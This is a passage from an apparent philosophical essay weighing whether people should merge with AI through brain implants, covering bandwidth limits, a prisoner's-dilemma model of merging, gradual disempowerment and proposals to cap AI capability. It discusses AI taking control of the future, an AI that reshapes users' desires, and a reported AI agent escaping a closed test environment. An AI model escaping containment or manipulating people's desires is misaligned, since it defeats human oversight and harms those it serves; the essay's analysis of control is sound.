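How people come to agree matters to both moral realists and subjectivists. Mill thought unity of opinion was desirable only if it resulted from "the fullest and freest comparison of opposite opinions". For a realist, agreement among people who reasoned separately is evidence that they are right, whereas agreement among ten thousand followers of one adviser is little better evidence than the adviser's own opinion. A subjectivist can't use agreement as evidence in this way, but can still care whose attitudes people end up with. Friends who come to love the same music by playing it to one another have formed that attitude themselves, but if a company edited it into them to sell concert tickets, they would share only the attitude the company wanted them to have.

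Noor could also protect herself while staying more open to correction. Moorhouse and MacAskill distinguish wanting a particular thing one believes is good from wanting to do what is good, whatever that turns out to be. Noor could leave her opinion of torture open to argument and make permanent only her desire to do what is right. She could then go on learning moral truths, if there are any. If there are none, she would have to decide which arguments to listen to and how far to let them change her present views. If she made that method permanent too, she could never correct a mistake in it.

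## Could people refuse to merge, and would refusing keep them free?

Objections to merging usually compare merged people with people today. Advocates reply that this is the wrong comparison, because nobody will be able to go on living as they do today. If AI is going to take control of the future from ordinary humans anyway, losing some autonomy to a machine in one's own head might be the smaller loss.

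### The argument for keeping up

Altman's 2017 post contains most of this argument, which runs roughly as follows:

1. Unless people destroy themselves first, someone will build AI that is smarter than they are.
2. If humans and AI both want to be the dominant species, they will come into conflict.
3. Humans who stay as they are will at best be the "biological bootloader" for digital intelligence. (A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and then has nothing more to do.)
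4. Humans who merge with AI will be on the same team as the AI.
5. So people should try to merge.

The prediction about smarter AI looks much more likely to be right now than it did in 2017. In November 2026 Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). Whether a smarter AI would want to dominate anyone is less clear, but people can prepare for that possibility without being sure of it.

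The step from conflict to merging is more doubtful. Merged people could still fight one another. Unless someone stopped companies from building AI systems with no human attached, merged people would also have to compete with machines that aren't slowed down by a brain. Chess is a discouraging precedent. For some years after a computer beat the world champion, a person working with a computer could beat a computer alone, but today's programs are so strong that a human partner adds little or nothing.

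### Is slow communication the bottleneck?

Elon Musk hopes to solve this with a faster connection. In August 2024, he said Neuralink's long-term goal was to let people communicate with AI at much higher volume (Fortune, 2024). In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Elon Musk*, he argues that people communicate at less than one bit per second on average, because a day has 86,400 seconds and nobody produces that many words or other tokens in a day. He said an AI that could send terabits would get bored waiting for them, and that for the AI it would be "like talking to a tree".

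His figure is a little unfair, since a word usually carries more than one bit and the average includes the hours people sleep. But more careful estimates are also low. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (Jiang, 2026) describes a survey by Zheng and Meister, which found that typing, movement, perception and memory all run at about 10 bits a second. The survey counted only information that changes the outcome of a task, such as which key a person presses but not how hard. Casey Harrell's speech implant is in the same range, at most about 16 bits a second.

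Musk thought implants might reach a megabit (a million bits) per second within five years. Jiang, who works on biomedical engineering in Shanghai, doubts that meaningful communication would grow as fast as the number of electrodes. A brain contains far more activity than its owner wants to express. The language system may activate a word that is only one of several candidates, and a person may prepare a movement and then cancel it. The user still has to select a thought, recognise it as what they meant and authorise it, which takes time however fast the link is. Zheng and Meister suggest, half in jest, that typing through a Neuralink with an enormous number of channels might be about as fast as a phone call.

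Jiang accepts that better implants could make communication faster and more reliable, especially for people with damaged nerves. The brain may also form plans much faster than the body can carry them out. Existing estimates could miss this because they come from people using their bodies.

Suppose an implant reaches the megabit per second that Musk wants. A person who can act on only 10 bits a second would need about 28 hours to check what the implant had sent in one second. Almost everything that passed between the person and the AI would go unchecked, and a faster link would make the checked share even smaller.

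In *Bandwidth Is Not the Bottleneck*, mdserruya makes a simpler objection, that bonobos and humans take in and send out information at effectively the same rate, so something else must explain why humans can do so much more. If that is right, people would need to think better, as well as communicate faster, to keep up with AI. In a merger, the machine would probably do most of that better thinking.

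### Who would be in charge?

Musk suggests that humans could be the AI's "source of will". He describes the brain as having a primitive limbic system, which produces the drives for food and sex, and a much smarter cortex, which plans and reasons but mostly works to satisfy those drives. Phones and computers already form a third layer. A far smarter AI might serve people as the cortex serves the limbic system.

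Brains show that intelligence can serve simpler drives. But the cortex and the limbic system evolved together in one body, and neither can survive without the other, whereas an AI might function well without people.

Self-government seems to depend on reflection, which in Musk's comparison is the cortex's job. If the machine took over that job, people would contribute only their appetites. A machine that aimed to satisfy those appetites could make its task easier by changing them, as the imaginary company did with Ines's.

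A faster link wouldn't fix this, because giving instructions quickly is different from having the power to enforce them. A king who can talk to his regent at any moment is still not in charge if the army obeys only the regent.

Hyperdimensional's *Humanity's Next Leap* offers a more attractive picture, in which everyone is like the chief executive of a vast company of AI workers. The essay argues that augmenting the brain is probably the only way to cope with all the information and inventions that AI will produce. But it concedes that the AI systems may interact in ways their owners don't understand in detail. Real chief executives don't understand everything their staff do either, and they stay in charge because they can hire outside auditors and dismiss people. A merged person would need similar powers, including the power to switch the machine off and still think well enough to judge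 what it had done. Judging the machine without its help gets harder as it does more of the person's thinking. The person might not notice the problem, since users of brain–computer interfaces tend to experience the machine's actions as their own.

Schneider argues that drastic enhancement could end the person who undergoes it. If she is right, merging to keep up could defeat its purpose, because the person who escapes unemployment or a hostile AI might be somebody else. She wants cultures and individuals to decide the future of the mind, but fear of falling behind makes it hard for either to decide freely.

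The philosopher Nicholas Agar makes a related case in his 2010 book *Humanity's End*. He objects to radical enhancement, which would raise people's abilities far beyond what humans can do now, but does not generally object to smaller improvements. He thinks that what a being should value depends partly on what kind of being it is. Radically enhanced people might therefore lose interest in the relationships and projects that humans rightly care about. They might keep pace with AI but preserve little of what people had hoped to save.

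Children also lose interest in much of what they love, and nobody thinks they should refuse to grow up. Agar can answer that adulthood is part of a human life, whereas radical enhancement would leave that life behind. His argument about uploading doesn't depend on this dispute. He presents it as a wager, like Pascal's on the existence of God. Nobody can be certain that an uploaded mind would be conscious, so a person who uploads risks losing everything, while someone who declines in a world with excellent medicine gives up much less. But the wager favors declining only if declining is fairly safe, and according to the keeping-up argument it isn't.

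### What refusing could cost

No implant yet gives a healthy person an advantage at work, so for now competition mostly pushes people towards relying on AI assistants. An undergraduate told Torres that nearly everyone in his pre-med cohort used AI for most of their coursework, because it freed time for internships. This is one student's impression, but if it is right, a classmate who writes every essay alone has less time for internships and still competes with the others for the same places.

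Deeper mergers could put people who refuse at a greater disadvantage. Musk expects people with implants to communicate very fast, but only with one another, because anyone without an implant couldn't absorb the signals quickly enough. An employee without one might be unable to follow a meeting of colleagues who have them.

Sotala (2009), in *Individualistic upload societies realistic?*, expected linked uploads to outcompete anyone who stayed separate. He compared them to an airline crew, where a co-pilot can repeat an instruction from flight control that the captain couldn't make out. Linked uploads could share knowledge this way almost instantly, and copies of the same person could trust one another as they trust themselves.

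A simple game makes the pressure to merge clearer. According to Fortune, Musk predicted that a person with a Neuralink implant could beat a professional video-game player by reacting faster. Suppose he is right, and that two equally good professionals, Ada and Ben, are deciding whether to merge. In each pair of numbers, the first is how well Ada's life goes overall and the second is how well Ben's does.

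| | Ben abstains | Ben merges |
|---|---|---|
| **Ada abstains** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **Ada merges** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If Ben abstains, Ada gets 4 by merging and 3 by abstaining. If Ben merges, she gets 2 by merging and 1 by abstaining. Whatever Ben does, she does better by merging, and the same is true for him. So both merge and get 2 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had abstained. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

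These numbers assume that a player who merges loses 1 point to surgery, worry and lost control, and that a merged player takes 2 points from an unmerged rival. Now suppose merging is good in itself, perhaps because it also cures the back pain both players get from sitting all day, so that it adds a point instead of removing one. If both merge, they get 4 each, up from the 3 they started with. Competition then pushes them towards something they already had reason to want.

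Whether the race is a trap therefore depends on whether a merger would be worth having if everyone had it. Faster reactions help a player win only if the opponent lacks them, whereas a cure for paralysis is worth just as much if every other paralysed person gets it. But even in the version of the game where merging benefits both players, one who refuses while the other merges still gets a payoff of 1.

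Ada and Ben could promise each other not to merge, but each would gain a point by breaking the promise. If they expected to play for years, Ada could threaten to merge as soon as Ben did, and this might make him keep his promise if she could find out whether he had merged. The threat works less well if merging can't be undone, because if Ben broke the promise once and Ada followed him, they would both be stuck at 2 points.

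Changing the rules would help more. A separate league for players with implants would remove both the advantage of merging and the disadvantage of abstaining. In the original game, a player who merged would then lose a point and gain nothing, so neither would merge. Anyone with a medical reason could still get an implant. Hyperdimensional expresses hope that people will be able to opt out of merging, but doubt that markets will allow it, and concludes that governments will probably have to protect those who do. Protecting them is difficult outside sport, because unmerged lawyers can't easily have their own courts, and a country that protected its unmerged workers might lose business to one that didn't.

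### Would people who refused stay free?

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that people could lose control of their lives even if they refuse implants and AI advisers. Governments, companies and cultures serve people partly because they need people. A government needs workers to tax and soldiers to fight for it, and a company needs staff. If AI does these jobs better and more cheaply, whoever runs these institutions has less reason to care what ordinary people want. The losses also reinforce one another, because companies that have grown rich on AI can press for laws that suit them. This could happen without any AI rebelling, and each step may look sensible at the time.

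Governments funded mainly by oil are a rough precedent. They can often ignore their citizens at less risk than governments that depend on income tax.

One reply is that people's votes and property don't depend on their usefulness. Pensioners do little paid work, but politicians still court them. That's fair, but pensioners live in countries whose governments depend on other people's work. If governments needed nobody's work, elections might continue without powerful people having to respect the results.

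Everyone might also have a loyal AI that looks after their interests and warns them of trouble. But an AI that serves one company or country well also helps it compete, so everyone could have a loyal AI and still not dare to slow down. The townspeople would be like Ada, who can see that she and Ben are heading for 2 points each but can't prevent it alone.

These replies give some hope that people could keep their influence if they acted together, but they don't show that refusing to merge would be enough. Merging might not be enough either, because an employer who doesn't need human workers would have little use for the human half of a merged one. Hyperdimensional suggests that people would contribute tacit knowledge, the know-how they can't put into words. This might keep them useful for a while, but they would lose that advantage if the AI learned it from them.

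Refusal at least protects people's thoughts and desires from direct editing. The townspeople might have little say in how the world was run, but they could still resent this and try to change it.

### Limiting AI instead of changing people

In 2017 Altman thought progress towards superhuman AI "probably cannot be stopped", though he also called for worldwide coordination. On 30 November 2026, he and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed that AI companies agree to limit that progress. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* gives keeping people in control as the reason both for building AI and for limiting how capable it becomes relative to people.

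The proposal would set limits on how much smarter than people AI can become, and would require a company to demonstrate adequate safeguards before it passes each new threshold. Reece (2026), in *Today's AI safety posts*, quotes the argument for the limits, which is that even a perfectly aligned AI (one with exactly the goals its makers intended) might be beyond human control if it were vastly beyond human understanding. This is also a problem for merging, because if people can't control something they don't understand, connecting it to their brains won't help unless they come to understand it.

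Shared limits are also a way out of the trap that Ada and Ben are in. According to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026 after an AI agent escaped from a closed test environment, and the company says the pause came "at a real competitive cost". A company that stops alone falls behind, as a person who abstains from merging would, but it loses much less ground if its competitors have to stop too.

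However, Constantin points out that the proposal doesn't say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies obeyed it or what would happen if they didn't. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, calls the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That goes a little too far, because a limit that moves only after a company has proved its safeguards could hold AI back for years, but only if someone other than the company judged the proof.

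Setting the limits "relative to people" also creates a difficulty, because OpenAI would let the limits rise as human capabilities grow. If implants made some people much more capable, companies could argue that this justified smarter AI, and everyone without an implant would fall further behind. To protect those who refuse to merge, the limits would have to be set relative to unenhanced people.

Burnham made his own proposal on the same day. He told a committee of British MPs that "humans must always retain control over AI systems", and said Britain would use its presidency of the G20 in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI. He wants countries to agree that:

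- AI does what people want, and people can tell when it is going wrong and step in;
- developers are open about the risks and quick to report incidents;
- independent experts can check how developers manage those risks;
- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine, and bad actors can't get hold of it.

Burnham's principle concerns control and doesn't limit how capable AI may become. The Straits Times reports in *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) that, according to Britain's AI Security Institute, today's techniques for making AI safe have serious weaknesses, and nobody has shown that they can be relied on as AI grows more capable. Until someone shows this, keeping humans in control may also require limiting how capable AI becomes.

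A rule that humans must stay in control could also become a formality if people merged. An official whose implant did nearly all the thinking would still, on paper, be a human making the decision. Governments would have to ask whether the official could have decided otherwise without the machine.

Enforcing limits would be hard. Hyperdimensional warns that governments would have to police software worldwide, by force if necessary, or put every AI data centre under a global institution. Inspecting only the largest data centres would be less intrusive, but it would still give the inspectors some of the central power that Hanson fears could itself lock in values.

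Even so, limits have an important advantage over merging because people can loosen them if they prove too strict. People who try limits first can still merge later, whereas a deep merger may be irreversible. Advocates of merging can reply that if the limits failed suddenly, there would be no time to invent the technology for merging. That is a good reason to continue research on brain–computer interfaces, but it doesn't require healthy people to merge now.
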